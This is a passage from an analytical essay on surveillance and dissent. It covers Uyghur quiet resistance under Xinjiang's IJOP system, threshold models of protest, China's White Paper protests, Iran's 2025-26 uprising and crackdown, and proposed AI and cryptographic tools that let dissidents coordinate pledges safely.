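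Some of these officials stopped doing the work properly. An official who had handled IJOP's alerts told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that there were too many to check seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, his team would ask whether the villager had just been working in the fields. If the villager agreed, they recorded that all was well. The official was not sure whether they did this out of conscience or exhaustion.

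Some of the people enforcing the system quietly failed to comply, at some risk to themselves. The app scored officials' performance and logged their location whenever they submitted a form, and the authorities also detained officials they judged disloyal. This non-compliance must have spared some villagers, though nobody knows how many. It did not stop the detentions, because local governments had arrest quotas. One official said his colleagues had met theirs by picking up drunkards, people who quarrelled and people they considered lazy, and accusing them of extremism.

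Current AI could make such evasion much harder. A language model could compare each official's form with records from the villager's phone and pick out officials whose villagers all gave the same answer.

### Who was there to see resistance

Outsiders could still live in Xinjiang when IJOP began. *Uneven State Territorialization*, by the geographer Sarah Tynen (2019), draws on fieldwork in Ürümqi between 2014 and 2017, so most of its material comes from before the camps were at their fullest. Musapir visited every year from 2012 to 2016 and afterwards relied mainly on Uyghurs abroad, online videos and a few guarded contacts in the region.

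Later evidence comes mostly from leaked files and people who got out. The files record people whom officials caught or suspected, so a family that has prayed in secret since 2017 without discovery will not appear in them. The people who got out were more likely to have foreign citizenship, relatives abroad or money. Both facts make it easy to underestimate what survived. But sympathetic researchers may also see defiance in acts that had ordinary motives, such as a man using his cousin's SIM card because he needed a phone.

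### Private disbelief behind a portrait

In 2016 Musapir saw a picture of Xi Jinping on the living-room wall of almost every Uyghur home visited in southern Xinjiang. Families hoped officials would see these displays, classify their household as "safe" and leave them alone. In one widely shared video from 2019, a mother tells her small son to kiss "grandfather Xi", and the boy runs to the picture. In another, a man uses a Uyghur folk melody to sing that Xi is our father and the Party is our mother. Recent exiles told Musapir that neighbourhood officials asked families to put up the portraits. Some people were therefore obeying officials, while others made the displays on their own to look safe.

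Taking part was easy at first, while taking a picture down was dangerous because officials inspected homes daily. Nobody has measured whether the displays protected anyone, but they were certainly not reliable protection. A former police officer estimates that the camps held around a quarter of the adults in his village near Hotan, in the same part of Xinjiang where nearly every living room had a portrait. The authorities could also charge anyone they thought was pretending with being a "two-faced person", which no show of loyalty could disprove.

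Scholars disagree about what to call this behaviour. Musapir describes it as a creative form of political action, but also writes that there is no space for open resistance and that life centres on survival. Tynen prefers "survivance", a term from Native American studies, to avoid sorting every act into either power or resistance. Her examples involve both, since people who hid from officials kept some control over their homes, but hiding also left them without legal residence and easier to push out of the city.

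Staged loyalty can be seen as submission because it gives the state the conduct it wants and, like all preference falsification, hides disbelievers from each other. Musapir cites the anthropologist Linda Green's observation that silence can be both a way to survive and a powerful means of control. Staged loyalty can also be seen as resistance, because the camps and home stays aimed to change what people believed, and a convincing performance kept their beliefs out of officials' reach.

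Whether dissent survives may depend on whether parents can pass it on to their children. A mother who praises Xi may protect her private disbelief, but her toddler does not know that she is acting. She can share her disbelief with him only by telling him the truth later, when he may be at a boarding school that teaches him in Chinese, or may repeat her words to a visiting official. Her pretense could therefore help to end that disbelief in the next generation.

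### Quiet non-compliance

Tynen's friends in Ürümqi avoided officials more than they defied them. One household sheltered a baby born outside the family planning rules and relatives who had never registered with the neighbourhood office. An inspector scanned a code at the door but did not come in to look. Friends knocked three times softly with one knuckle so that the family could tell them from the police. Six other people told Tynen that they had not registered either. They risked eviction or worse but gained more time in the city.

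People also kept practising their religion. During Ramadan, when officials and neighbours watched for people who weren't eating, one man carried a half-empty Pepsi bottle as a prop, and a woman pretended to sip tea whenever her boss looked at her. The man later moved in with Han flatmates because his Uyghur flatmate worked for the neighbourhood office. He expected them to know too little about Islam to notice that he was fasting. A woman in a poor district told Tynen in a whisper that families still recited the Quran for the dead.

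These practices became harder to sustain as searches intensified. Another of Tynen's friends hid her family's Quran and prayer mats in the basement, then threw everything out. In the countryside in 2016, Musapir heard that people who could not bring themselves to burn sacred books had thrown them into rivers, and that the books had blocked some irrigation canal sluice gates. The owners gave up the books because keeping them was dangerous, but they avoided desecrating them.

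Poorer Uyghurs broke rules to earn a living. Police cleared unlicensed traders from one market, but Tynen found it crowded again two hours later. After the authorities closed the licensed shops there for demolition in May 2017, women still sold socks and underwear from blankets, with less stock to hide when the police came. The trading probably had no political aim, but it shows that people will keep breaking a rule when obeying it means going hungry.

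Discarding a phone was a poor way to hide. As surveillance tightened in 2017, many people buried their smartphones, threw them into rivers, or wiped them and deleted their contacts abroad, according to Musapir. The Taipei Times (2019) reports that some buried them in the desert, and cites a warning from Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch that this could later count against the owners if IJOP lost track of the phone. In June 2017 the Party command circulated a list of people who kept disconnecting. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts at least 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account three or more times since September 2015.

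Wiping a phone therefore removed the evidence on it, but going silent or repeatedly changing accounts created new evidence.

### Talk among trusted people

After 2017, Uyghur families had good reason to be careful even at home. One Uyghur told Musapir that people did not even dare to think. Survivors told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that interrogators had tortured them to get the names of others. Detainees heard that things would go better for them and their families if they named at least three people. Children could give their parents away without meaning to.

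Communication with relatives abroad nearly stopped, and most families had none for one to three years from 2017. Aylin, who lives outside China, told Human Rights Watch that police had questioned her mother about how long she had owned her phone number. Her mother then used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card and called Aylin with it. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son.

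Where people could still talk, they disguised what they said. Uyghurs commonly said that someone in a camp was "studying", which borrowed the government's own language and was safer to say on the phone. Musapir reached a few people inside Xinjiang through chat rooms and video games. They wrote as little as possible and rarely in Uyghur. Some elderly mothers ended calls with "Xi Jinping bless you". A daughter abroad could learn from such a call that her mother was alive and perhaps afraid, but little else.

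Losing the Uyghur language may do more lasting damage than losing any one conversation. Children must speak Chinese in public, even to their parents, and a newer saying is that grandparents and grandchildren now need a translator. Speaking Uyghur also partly protected what people said at home, because few of the Han officials who stayed with them understood it.

### Public criticism, at home and from abroad

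Open criticism inside Xinjiang almost disappeared, but some people found ways to show what had happened without saying it. In August 2019 Uyghurs abroad began to collect short videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which people stood silently in front of photographs of relatives who had apparently vanished. Some of them wept. They showed their faces and family connections on a Chinese platform, so they could hardly have hoped to remain anonymous to the police. Foreign news outlets reported on the videos, but nobody outside could establish what happened to the people in them. A video staged to show unity, with a Han official playing the part of a family member, also revealed a father's absence. In it, a boy asks whether his father can stay if he comes home, and his mother says she doesn't know whether he can come.

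Police detained Abduqadir Jalalidin, a poet and professor, in 2018. Fellow detainees memorised a poem he composed in a camp and recited it after their release. It eventually reached his family and readers abroad, and an English translation appeared in 2020. Software cannot detect a memorised poem, but the people who carried it out had to trust everyone they recited it to.

Fiction offers much weaker evidence. Perhat Tursun wrote his novel *The Backstreets* before the camps opened, and its English translation came out in 2022 while he was reportedly serving a 16-year sentence. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, a group in Washington, counts more than 380 intellectuals who have disappeared since 2017, so probably no one could publish such a book in Xinjiang now.

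The loudest criticism came from people who left. The authorities had confiscated Uyghurs' passports, but in 2017 the poet Tahir Hamut Izgil got his family out by claiming that his daughter needed medical treatment in the United States. In 2018 Sayragul Sauytbay, an ethnic Kazakh who had worked as a teacher in a camp, crossed illegally into Kazakhstan and described the camp in court. Ethnic Kazakhs generally had a better chance of escape or rescue than Uyghurs because many had relatives across the border who could campaign for them.

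In 2017 a detained friend's daughter phoned Gulbahar Jelilova, a Uyghur trader and citizen of Kazakhstan, and persuaded her to travel to Ürümqi, where police arrested her. She spent more than 15 months in cells so crowded that women took turns to sleep. Byler thinks her foreign citizenship got her released. She then told her story on a Uyghur television channel in Turkey. The Party command was also watching people who had emigrated. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports that IJOP had found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

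By testifying, witnesses abroad endangered their relatives in Xinjiang, whom the authorities could also use as leverage, as they did in the operation against Uyghurs in Syria. Their testimony still achieved more than anything people could do inside the region. It filled the Xinjiang Victims Database, a public archive of missing people, and helped bring about an American law that since 2022 has presumed that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labour. But the economic pressure was limited. Direct exports from Xinjiang to the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union rose by 465 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to Chinese customs data.

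### No organisations and almost no street protest

No independent organisation of Uyghurs or Kazakhs is known to have operated inside Xinjiang after 2017. The most prominent Uyghur critic, the economist Ilham Tohti, had already received a life sentence in 2014. Organising needs repeated contact between people who trust each other. The authorities recorded who met, travelled or stayed with whom, and treated a link to a suspect as grounds for detention. They also detained people for belonging to non-political Quran study groups on WeChat.

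Street protest returned once, in November 2022, when residents of Ürümqi marched against Covid controls after an apartment fire killed at least ten people during a lockdown. The crowds appeared to be mostly Han, although the dead were Uyghurs. *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, an article in Foreign Policy, cites witnesses who describe a wave of arbitrary detentions in the city afterwards that specifically targeted young Uyghurs. Under the same surveillance, Han residents could therefore still sometimes gather in public, while Uyghurs who joined them or merely lived nearby risked detention.

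Surveillance was only part of the reason Uyghurs stopped protesting. Mass detention removed many of the people who might have led or joined a protest. The government also sentenced more than half a million people in Xinjiang to prison between 2017 and 2021, which would have frightened their relatives even without surveillance software. IJOP spread the fear to people who had never attracted official attention, because they could not assume they were safe either.

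### After Chen Quanguo

Chen left in December 2021, after most of the camps had closed or changed function. His successor, Ma Xingrui, removed the most visible police measures and at first relaxed some controls. The best account of what followed comes from Zhang Yabo, a Han police officer who served in Hotan from 2014, resigned in late 2023 and fled China. Chinese authorities have since frozen his bank accounts and threatened his family. He provided documents for the Foreign Policy article to verify his service, but his account mainly describes one village and the surrounding area.

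In early 2023, according to Zhang, officials received new detention quotas, this time for terms of up to 15 days. To fill them, they searched the previous ten years of residents' lives for disobedience. People could be detained for missing a weekly flag-raising, refusing unpaid communal work or owning dumbbells. Short detentions are harder for outsiders to notice than camps, and detaining a few people can frighten a whole village. The article does not mention IJOP's role, but its records, or similar ones, would have made such a search much easier.

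The new offences are also evidence that people still refused state demands. Some villagers turned down jobs the state assigned them in other areas, under a programme that recorded 3.4 million worker transfers by 2025. Officials responded with extra Chinese lessons and with meetings that could last until two or three in the morning. Those who kept refusing went to detention cells, where Zhang says officials deliberately made them suffer until they obeyed. This was open non-compliance by individuals, and it seems to have delayed their transfer at best. Because officials had quotas to meet, some people they punished may not have refused anything.

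Zhang thinks that religious belief and custom in his area had been effectively eradicated by the time he left. The authorities had forbidden people to pray at home, read the Quran or fast, and guards stood day and night at one of the few remaining mosques. He was well placed to see public religion disappear, but villagers would have been very unlikely to tell a police officer that they prayed silently.

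Xi seems to have doubted that the victory was complete. He declared the region's policies a success in 2020, but on a visit to Ürümqi in August 2023 he warned of hidden dangers and called for a renewed focus on security. In July 2025 the government replaced Ma with Chen Xiaojiang, and has since placed Ma under investigation for corruption. No witness comparable to Zhang has described village life since then. The latest figures are government counts of workers moved and goods exported.

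Zhang watched his village shrink as the transfers took away working-age people, leaving mostly the old, the sick and young children. Some of the children drowned because nobody was looking after them.

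## Mass protest when everyone expects to be identified

Uyghurs in Xinjiang almost stopped protesting in public, but they faced mass detention as well as cameras and databases. In Iran and in other parts of China, people have joined large protests even though they could expect the police to identify them afterwards. Whether someone takes that risk depends partly on how many others take it too.

### One person in a hundred

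In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group he would have to see join first. At that point the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, including the risk of arrest. A few "instigators" have a threshold of zero and will riot alone. Respectable citizens may wait until 80 or 90 per cent have joined.

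His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Raising the second person's threshold from 1 to 2 changes the crowd's average threshold by only 0.01, but then nobody joins the first rioter and the riot ends with one participant.

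Turnout is therefore a poor guide to how much people want to act. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) compare Granovetter's crowd with a much keener group that never acts because nobody will go first. This would happen, for example, if all 100 people would join once one other person had acted.

A government can stop the example crowd by removing any one member. Removing the instigator prevents the protest entirely, and removing the person whose threshold is 50 stalls it at 50 people. The government may not need to arrest anyone. If each person waits for one more participant because they expect cameras to identify them, the thresholds run from 1 to 100 and nobody starts.

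A shared shock has the opposite effect. Suppose food prices double overnight and everyone's threshold falls by five, or to zero for those already below five. Six people will now act alone, and the police would have to remove six of the early joiners to stop the rest.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than the one in the example. Many people in a city have about the same threshold, and some act on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour made the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, and so more predictable. Presumably someone who joins slightly before their threshold is reached can fill the gap left by a missing person. This makes it harder to stop a protest by arresting a few people, but it also makes uprisings a little easier to predict.

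The greater difficulty for the state is that preference falsification hides people's thresholds from the police, as well as from other potential protesters. A state that reads private messages may find out who is angry, but a threshold also depends on how much a person fears arrest and trusts others to come, and people may not know their own until they see a crowd. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, notes that threshold models became one of the main explanations of the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010. These models explain well why the uprisings surprised almost everyone, but they are much less useful for predicting the next one, because researchers can usually infer thresholds only from who turned up.

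Identification weakens the protection that a large crowd used to give protesters. If the police can arrest 500 people in a night, a protester in a crowd of 1,000 has a 50 per cent chance of arrest, and one in a crowd of 100,000 has a 0.5 per cent chance. With footage and phone records, the police can keep making arrests after the crowd has gone. At 500 a day for six months, they could arrest 90,000 people, or 90 per cent of the larger crowd. People who would once have joined because the crowd was big would then have much less reason to.

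### What the fear of being watched deters

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they fear being watched and punished. The legal scholar Jon Penney measured one in a 2016 study by comparing how often people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents. Readership, which had been rising, dropped at once and then kept falling. The study measured reading rather than protest, and most readers had little reason to expect arrest.

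In 2026 Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier applied the argument to AI in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, published on Schneier on Security. They argue that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority each make people censor themselves, and that each adds to the others. AI combines them because software can now do analysis that used to need people. They worry most about the effect on slow changes in morals. Same-sex relationships and marijuana became accepted only after a counterculture experimented with them while they were still illegal. If software detected every offence and fined people immediately, few could experiment in this way.

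The essay contains no measurements, and its conclusion that social progress would become "impossible" is too strong. Iranian women continued to appear without headscarves in front of cameras that could identify them.

Amnesty International's 2026 findings from Argentina come from people who live with newer surveillance tools. Amnesty concludes that surveillance has reduced participation in protests and made activists take more precautions. Common Dreams reports that President Javier Milei's government bought licences in 2024 and 2025 for Maltego, which collects information about people from social media and other sources, and for the facial recognition service Clearview AI. It also bought drones that track people automatically.

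Amnesty documented the purchases, but its evidence for their effect consists of testimony from activists and journalists. One journalist said she used to give her opinion on everything and now uses social media only for recreation. Ana Tapia, who protests against pension cuts, described drones hovering within six feet of her head, which is threatening whether or not they identify anyone. She also said that the authorities had fully identified her group long ago, so identification has not stopped everyone. The published accounts include no count of marchers before and after the purchases, and interviews with people who still protest cannot show how many gave up.

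### Facial recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

The most careful study of how such tools affect unrest is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which covers China. It combines data on 9,267 incidents of unrest that news media reported between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. Those records include 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition AI.

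Comparing cities with more and less of this software would be misleading, because unrest led officials to buy it. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much places usually differ, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Police departments that had bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

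The researchers got around this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside officials' control. Their software searched 18 weather measurements for combinations that predicted unrest, particularly on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more AI.

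Police AI reduced the unrest associated with favourable weather. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, one standard deviation more favourable weather was associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside security, such as hospitals and schools.

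Officials still chose how much AI to buy, so places with more of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues found that earlier unrest, police hiring and local leaders' career prospects did not explain the result. The main estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Three-quarters of the incidents were demands or threats rather than protests, although the researchers found similar results for each type. Chinese censors also influence which incidents reach the news.

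The incident data end in 2020, before police could use today's language models to read messages, and no later study appears to have repeated the test. The researchers also say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their study measured the local disturbances of an ordinary year. Preventing a quarter of these helps a government, but a national shock lowers people's thresholds for protesting in every city at once, including cities whose police have the best equipment.

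### The White Paper protests

Such a shock came in November 2022. The month before, a man had hung banners on Sitong Bridge in Beijing attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator". Police quickly detained him and nobody joined him, but pictures of his slogans spread abroad and some people in China copied them.

After the apartment fire in Ürümqi, people gathered in several cities to mourn the dead and oppose the lockdowns, and some also made political demands. Hundreds of millions of people had lived under the same rules, so a protester could reasonably guess that strangers were angry about them too. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the protests their name. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the blank sheets made the protests harder to suppress, because they expressed dissent without forbidden words. Software that searches for banned words finds none on a blank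 page, and police have to explain what is illegal about holding one.

Cameras did not stop people from gathering in some of the most heavily watched cities in the world, but within days the police could use other records to identify protesters. CNN reported that an officer phoned one Beijing protester because a phone mast had recorded the protester's phone near the site. Cao Zhixin, a book editor who had attended a vigil in Beijing, recorded a video in case she disappeared. Police took her away in December, and she spent about four months in detention.

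Nobody has published a reliable count of the protesters the authorities detained while lifting the Covid controls. They appear to have detained only a small share of the crowds, but that may have been enough to deter the rest, since each detention frightened friends who had also been there. No protest has since spread across China in the same way, although Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor has recorded thousands of smaller ones, mostly about wages and housing. The end of the lockdowns also removed the grievance that had united the crowds, so the lack of a second national protest is weak evidence that the detentions deterred people.

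### Iran's uprising

Iranian protesters received much clearer notice that the state knew who they were. Protests began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed. According to The Indian Express' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026), the authorities soon texted some protesters that their "presence at illegal gatherings" had been noted and advised them to stay away. Researchers think the authorities probably used phone location data.

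The Iranian state had spent years preparing for mass protest. Iranians must register their phones and SIM cards to use mobile networks, and since about 2019 a central digital identity has linked people to what they do online. Security cameras, including many on private property, send live video to the government. A system called SIAM lets officials track a phone's location and slow its data connection.

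The protests grew anyway. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* reports that they reached all 31 provinces and about 190 cities before the government cut off the internet. Everyone can see a currency collapse and knows that others can see it too. It also leaves people with less savings and fewer prospects to lose by joining, so it may lower the threshold for protesting more than an abstract grievance does. Surveillance may still have kept many people at home; nobody knows how large the crowds would have been without it.

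Iran's authorities shut down internet and mobile connections on the evening of 8 January, according to Global Issues' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026). A blackout hides a crowd from people waiting to see how many others have joined. This one also made the killing that followed much harder to document.

The Center for Human Rights in Iran interviewed witnesses in smaller cities across eight provinces for *Unreported Atrocities* (2026). The witnesses said that orders to shoot to kill went out between eight and nine o'clock that evening. They described snipers, laser sights and heavy machine guns, and said that security forces also shot bystanders and people helping the wounded.

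Anastasopoulos and Lian emphasise the role of foreign militias, but these witnesses said that the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Guards' command, did most of the killing on 8 and 9 January. The government therefore relied mainly on Iranians to shoot other Iranians, and enough of them obeyed to end an uprising that its surveillance had failed to prevent.

### How many people died

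Estimates of the death toll differ almost twelvefold. HRANA, the news agency of a US-based human rights group, confirms each death through activists inside Iran. The opposition broadcaster Iran International relies on anonymous officials who described internal reports. *Time* magazine published a figure from two senior Health Ministry officials. Washington Examiner's *Iran may have killed over 30,000 protesters in two days* compares that figure with data from Iranian doctors.

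| Who gives the figure | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Includes security personnel and 690 people it calls terrorists |
| Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 | Protesters in 15 provinces |
| HRANA, by February | At least 7,015 | Confirmed deaths only |
| Iranian doctors | 16,500 | Doctors' data |
| Health Ministry officials, to *Time* | 30,000 | 8 and 9 January only |
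| Iran International | More than 36,500 | Attributed to a Revolutionary Guards report |

The government's figure is probably too low. A UN fact-finding mission said credible information pointed to a "much higher" number, according to Iran International's *UN probe says Iran protest deaths likely far higher than official figures* (2026). The Associated Press reports in TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026) that Iran has undercounted deaths in past unrest, while HRANA's counts have proved accurate.

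The highest figures are also doubtful. *Time* could not verify the officials' number. *Deeply Conflicting Casualty Figures Continue to Shape the Narrative*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, contrasts HRANA's method with totals that seem to be loose estimates. In early February HRANA had confirmed more than 6,400 deaths among protesters and was checking over 11,000 other cases. Confirming all of them would have brought its total to about 17,500. The best-supported minimum is 7,000 deaths, and the true number could be several times higher.

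### After the crowds went home

Identification mattered most in the following weeks. Iranians and an unnamed security official said that, as the government restored some internet access, security forces used facial recognition and phone data to identify suspected protesters, then detained them and questioned them for hours. Some people who had posted about the protests lost their SIM cards or had trouble with their bank accounts. A researcher at Holistic Resilience, a digital rights group, told The Indian Express that the government gets a long list of names and can visit everyone on it a month or two later. Some Iranians said the software or location data had wrongly identified them.

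Much of the hunt for protesters used older methods. Armed agents stopped cars at checkpoints and searched passengers' phones, and others raided houses at night. They also watched hospitals, where they could identify protesters by their gunshot wounds. ABC News' *1 month after Iran regime’s deadliest crackdown, the death toll mounts* describes wounded people asking doctors on social media how to treat themselves at home. The authorities arrested several doctors who had helped the wounded. No public evidence shows how many arrests depended on AI.

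Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a Revolutionary Guards statement that intelligence and security forces had summoned at least 11,000 people by 26 January. By 17 February the authorities had referred 10,538 people for prosecution and issued 8,843 indictments. They had made about 260 referrals a day since the shootings began, and at that pace they could refer about 95,000 people in a year.

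The official arrest figures conflict. In September the police chief, Ahmadreza Radan, put arrests at 6,000, according to Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026). That is fewer than the number of people referred for prosecution by February. He may have counted only arrests by his own force. HRANA had counted more than 51,500 arrests by early February.

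The risk to each protester depends on how many people protested, which is also disputed. Anastasopoulos and Lian write of millions, while Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) gives tens of thousands, which seems low if HRANA's count of arrests is roughly right. A total of 51,500 arrests would mean about one for every 39 protesters if 2 million people protested, or about one for every two if 100,000 did.

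Punishment continued for months. Reuters reports that Pouriya, a 21-year-old engineering student, had already spent days in jail for filming protests in his home town when investigators summoned him again in March and accused him of taking part in killing a local official. Intelligence officers threatened to arrest a woman over Instagram posts by her daughter, a student in Istanbul. State media broadcast confessions and news of detained protesters' executions, so many more people learned of the penalties than were directly targeted.

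A failed uprising also reveals thresholds that the police could not see beforehand, because time-stamped footage and phone records show who came out first. If the police break up Granovetter's crowd after ten people have joined and jail all ten, the lowest remaining threshold is 10, so the next shock has to lower everyone's threshold by ten before anybody will start. The killings and arrests may also have made some relatives and friends more willing to act, which would partly offset this.

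So far, fear seems to have been stronger than the desire to protest. Many Iranians told Reuters that people who were tempted to protest were paralysed with fear. Surveillance is only one likely reason, since Iranians had also seen security forces shoot into crowds. The United States and Israel then attacked Iran, and Iranian officials have accused protesters of helping hostile countries.

Some collective protest has survived in a less exposed form. On 16 September 2026, shopkeepers in several cities in western Iran closed their businesses to mark four years since Mahsa Amini's death in police custody, which set off the 2022 protests. Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026), which relies on videos and messages from residents, reports that they closed despite a heavy security presence. The shopkeepers could not expect anonymity, because the police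 know who owns each shop. But staying at home keeps them out of the line of fire, and they can claim to have been ill.

Closing a shop is still risky for someone who stands out. Mohammad Ali Saedinia, a prominent businessman, closed every branch of his confectionery chain in support of the January protests. Weeks later, a state-affiliated news agency published a letter supposedly signed by him. ABC News discusses the letter in its coverage of forced confessions. The police would find it much harder to single out one shopkeeper if every shop on the street had closed.

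## Personal AI agents and other AI tools for dissidents

A shopkeeper who wants to close in protest would run less risk if he knew beforehand that the whole street would close too. Software could help people arrange this without exposing themselves. It could also do other work for dissidents who have little time or money.

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, with access to that person's messages, files or accounts. Unlike a chatbot that answers one request at a time, it can carry out a task in many steps, such as reading a week's messages, looking up the senders and drafting replies. Activists already use separate AI tools for several of the tasks below, but no public account describes one agent that does them all for a dissident.

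| Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking a phone for spyware | Tools exist; an agent that runs them is a proposal |
| Spotting fake contacts and infiltrators | Bot detectors exist; finding infiltrators is a proposal |
| Translating and publishing | In use |
| Disguising an author's writing | Tested in experiments |
| Legal, security and strategic advice | General chatbots exist; specialised advisers are mostly proposals |
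| Documenting abuses | In use |
| Finding allies without exposure | Designs exist; researchers have tested part of the idea on students |

### What activists do with AI

Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit searches a phone for traces of known spyware such as Pegasus. *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos 2025) lists it and Signal among activists' AI tools. But the toolkit mainly compares a phone's records with a list of known traces, and Signal's encryption does not depend on AI. An AI agent could run the toolkit every week and explain the results to someone with no technical training, but the toolkit would still miss spyware whose traces nobody has published.

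Finding infiltrators is harder. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth 2025) describes a Harvard workshop in December 2024 where some participants thought predictive AI could identify infiltrators before they did any harm. Dissidents would then face their own version of the calibration dilemma. Suppose a group of 200 includes two informers, and the software is right about 90 per cent of both informers and loyal members. On average it would flag 1.8 informers and 19.8 loyal members, so 11 out of 12 accusations would be false. A police force might tolerate that error rate, but expelling 20 loyal members would do the group the kind of damage it feared from the informers.

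An agent could also check whether a friend's messages still sound like the friend. That check would probably have failed against the software that copied an Iranian activist's style from his posts and took over his conversations. Asking a question whose answer the two friends agreed on in person is a better check and needs no AI.

Activists have used AI most visibly in publishing. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, a group of Latin American media organisations presented the news through two AI-generated newscasters, which hid real reporters from the government. In Belarus, an AI-generated candidate for the February 2024 parliamentary elections drew attention to the risks that opposition figures faced, though the police can still look for the people who run such a candidate. AI translation also helps dissidents, just as it helped the Chinese operator who spied on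 Uyghurs in Syria without knowing Arabic. A witness who speaks only Uyghur can now produce a readable English statement in minutes.

Using AI for advice carries more risk. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026), a report on a second Harvard workshop held in December 2025, suggests that models trained on the history of civil resistance could answer organisers' questions, or play the part of the government while a group tests its plans. But language models invent facts, tend to agree with whoever is asking, and may know little about local conditions. A protester who gets wrong advice about which street is safe may be killed. Workshop participants largely agreed that people should keep responsibility for strategy.

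The strongest documented result comes from Russia, where activists used AI to examine millions of hours of polling station video from the 2018 presidential election. The software counted the people who entered, voted and left, and flagged unusual movements near the ballot boxes. The activists used these results to identify likely ballot stuffing. No volunteer group could have watched that much footage, since even one million hours would take 500 people working full time for a year. But the activists relied on the government's own cameras, and according to a workshop participant, the government stopped releasing election footage after they published their findings.

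### Speaking up only if others do

Dissidents most need a safe way to learn who would act with them, and none of these tools provides one. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) gives an example. One employee has signed a public letter against her employer's policy. Four others agree with the letter, but the first will sign only if hers would be at least the second name, the second only if hers would be at least the third, and the last two only if theirs would be at least the fifth. The first two sign in turn, and then the letter stalls at three names, because either of the others would be only the fourth.

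If the last two could sign in private and have their names published together, the letter would go from three names to five and everyone would have the protection they wanted. Cashman calls this a Social Assurance Contract. An administrator collects signatures in secret and publishes them all once there are enough. If too few people sign, the administrator destroys the list without publishing it.

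Private pledges solve the problem of who goes first. If 100 people would each join a protest once one other person had acted, two pledges are enough to bring out all 100. Pledges do much less to overcome fear. If cameras make each person in Granovetter's crowd wait for one more participant than before, every possible group includes someone who would join only if it were larger, so no set of pledges would take effect.

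Even when pledges work, the gain can be small. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) models people who each have a rough idea of how favourable conditions are. In its numerical example, people speak openly once conditions reach 0.643 on the model's scale, and sign a conditional pledge once they reach 0.618.

In the nearest experiment, Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht asked university students to vote on whether transgender women should compete in women's college sports. According to Cashman, linking names to votes discouraged students from expressing controversial views. When students could set the share of like-minded votes required before their own became public, their willingness to be identified depended on that share. The students risked awkward conversations, a much smaller penalty than the prison time a dissident may face.

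A personal agent could make pledging easier. A nurse might tell her agent that she will join a one-day strike if 1,000 others do, including 20 from her own hospital. It would read each proposal, check that nobody had changed the wording, encrypt her pledge and send it through a relay network at a random time. Nobody is known to have built this for dissidents, and the encryption would work just as well without AI.

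### How the pledges stay locked

*SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) describes a petition whose encrypted signatures open only when a set number of people have signed, and implements it with ElGamal encryption. On an elliptic curve, ElGamal uses the same kind of arithmetic as the key exchange between two phones. The petition has a secret number *s* and a public point *S* = *sG*, where *G* is the public starting point. The nurse's phone turns her pledge into a point *M*, picks a random number *r*, and sends two points, *R* = *rG* and *C* = *M* + *rS*. Only someone who knows *s* can recover the pledge, by calculating *sR*, which equals *rS*, and subtracting it from *C*.

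Whoever held *s* could read every pledge, so a safer design divides it among several trustees, a technique called threshold decryption. Suppose *s* is 7 and any two of three trustees should be able to open the pledges. The organisers choose a line that starts at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give the trustees its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two trustees can work out the line from their heights and so find its starting point, but one trustee can't, because lines from many different starting points pass through any single height. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about *s*.

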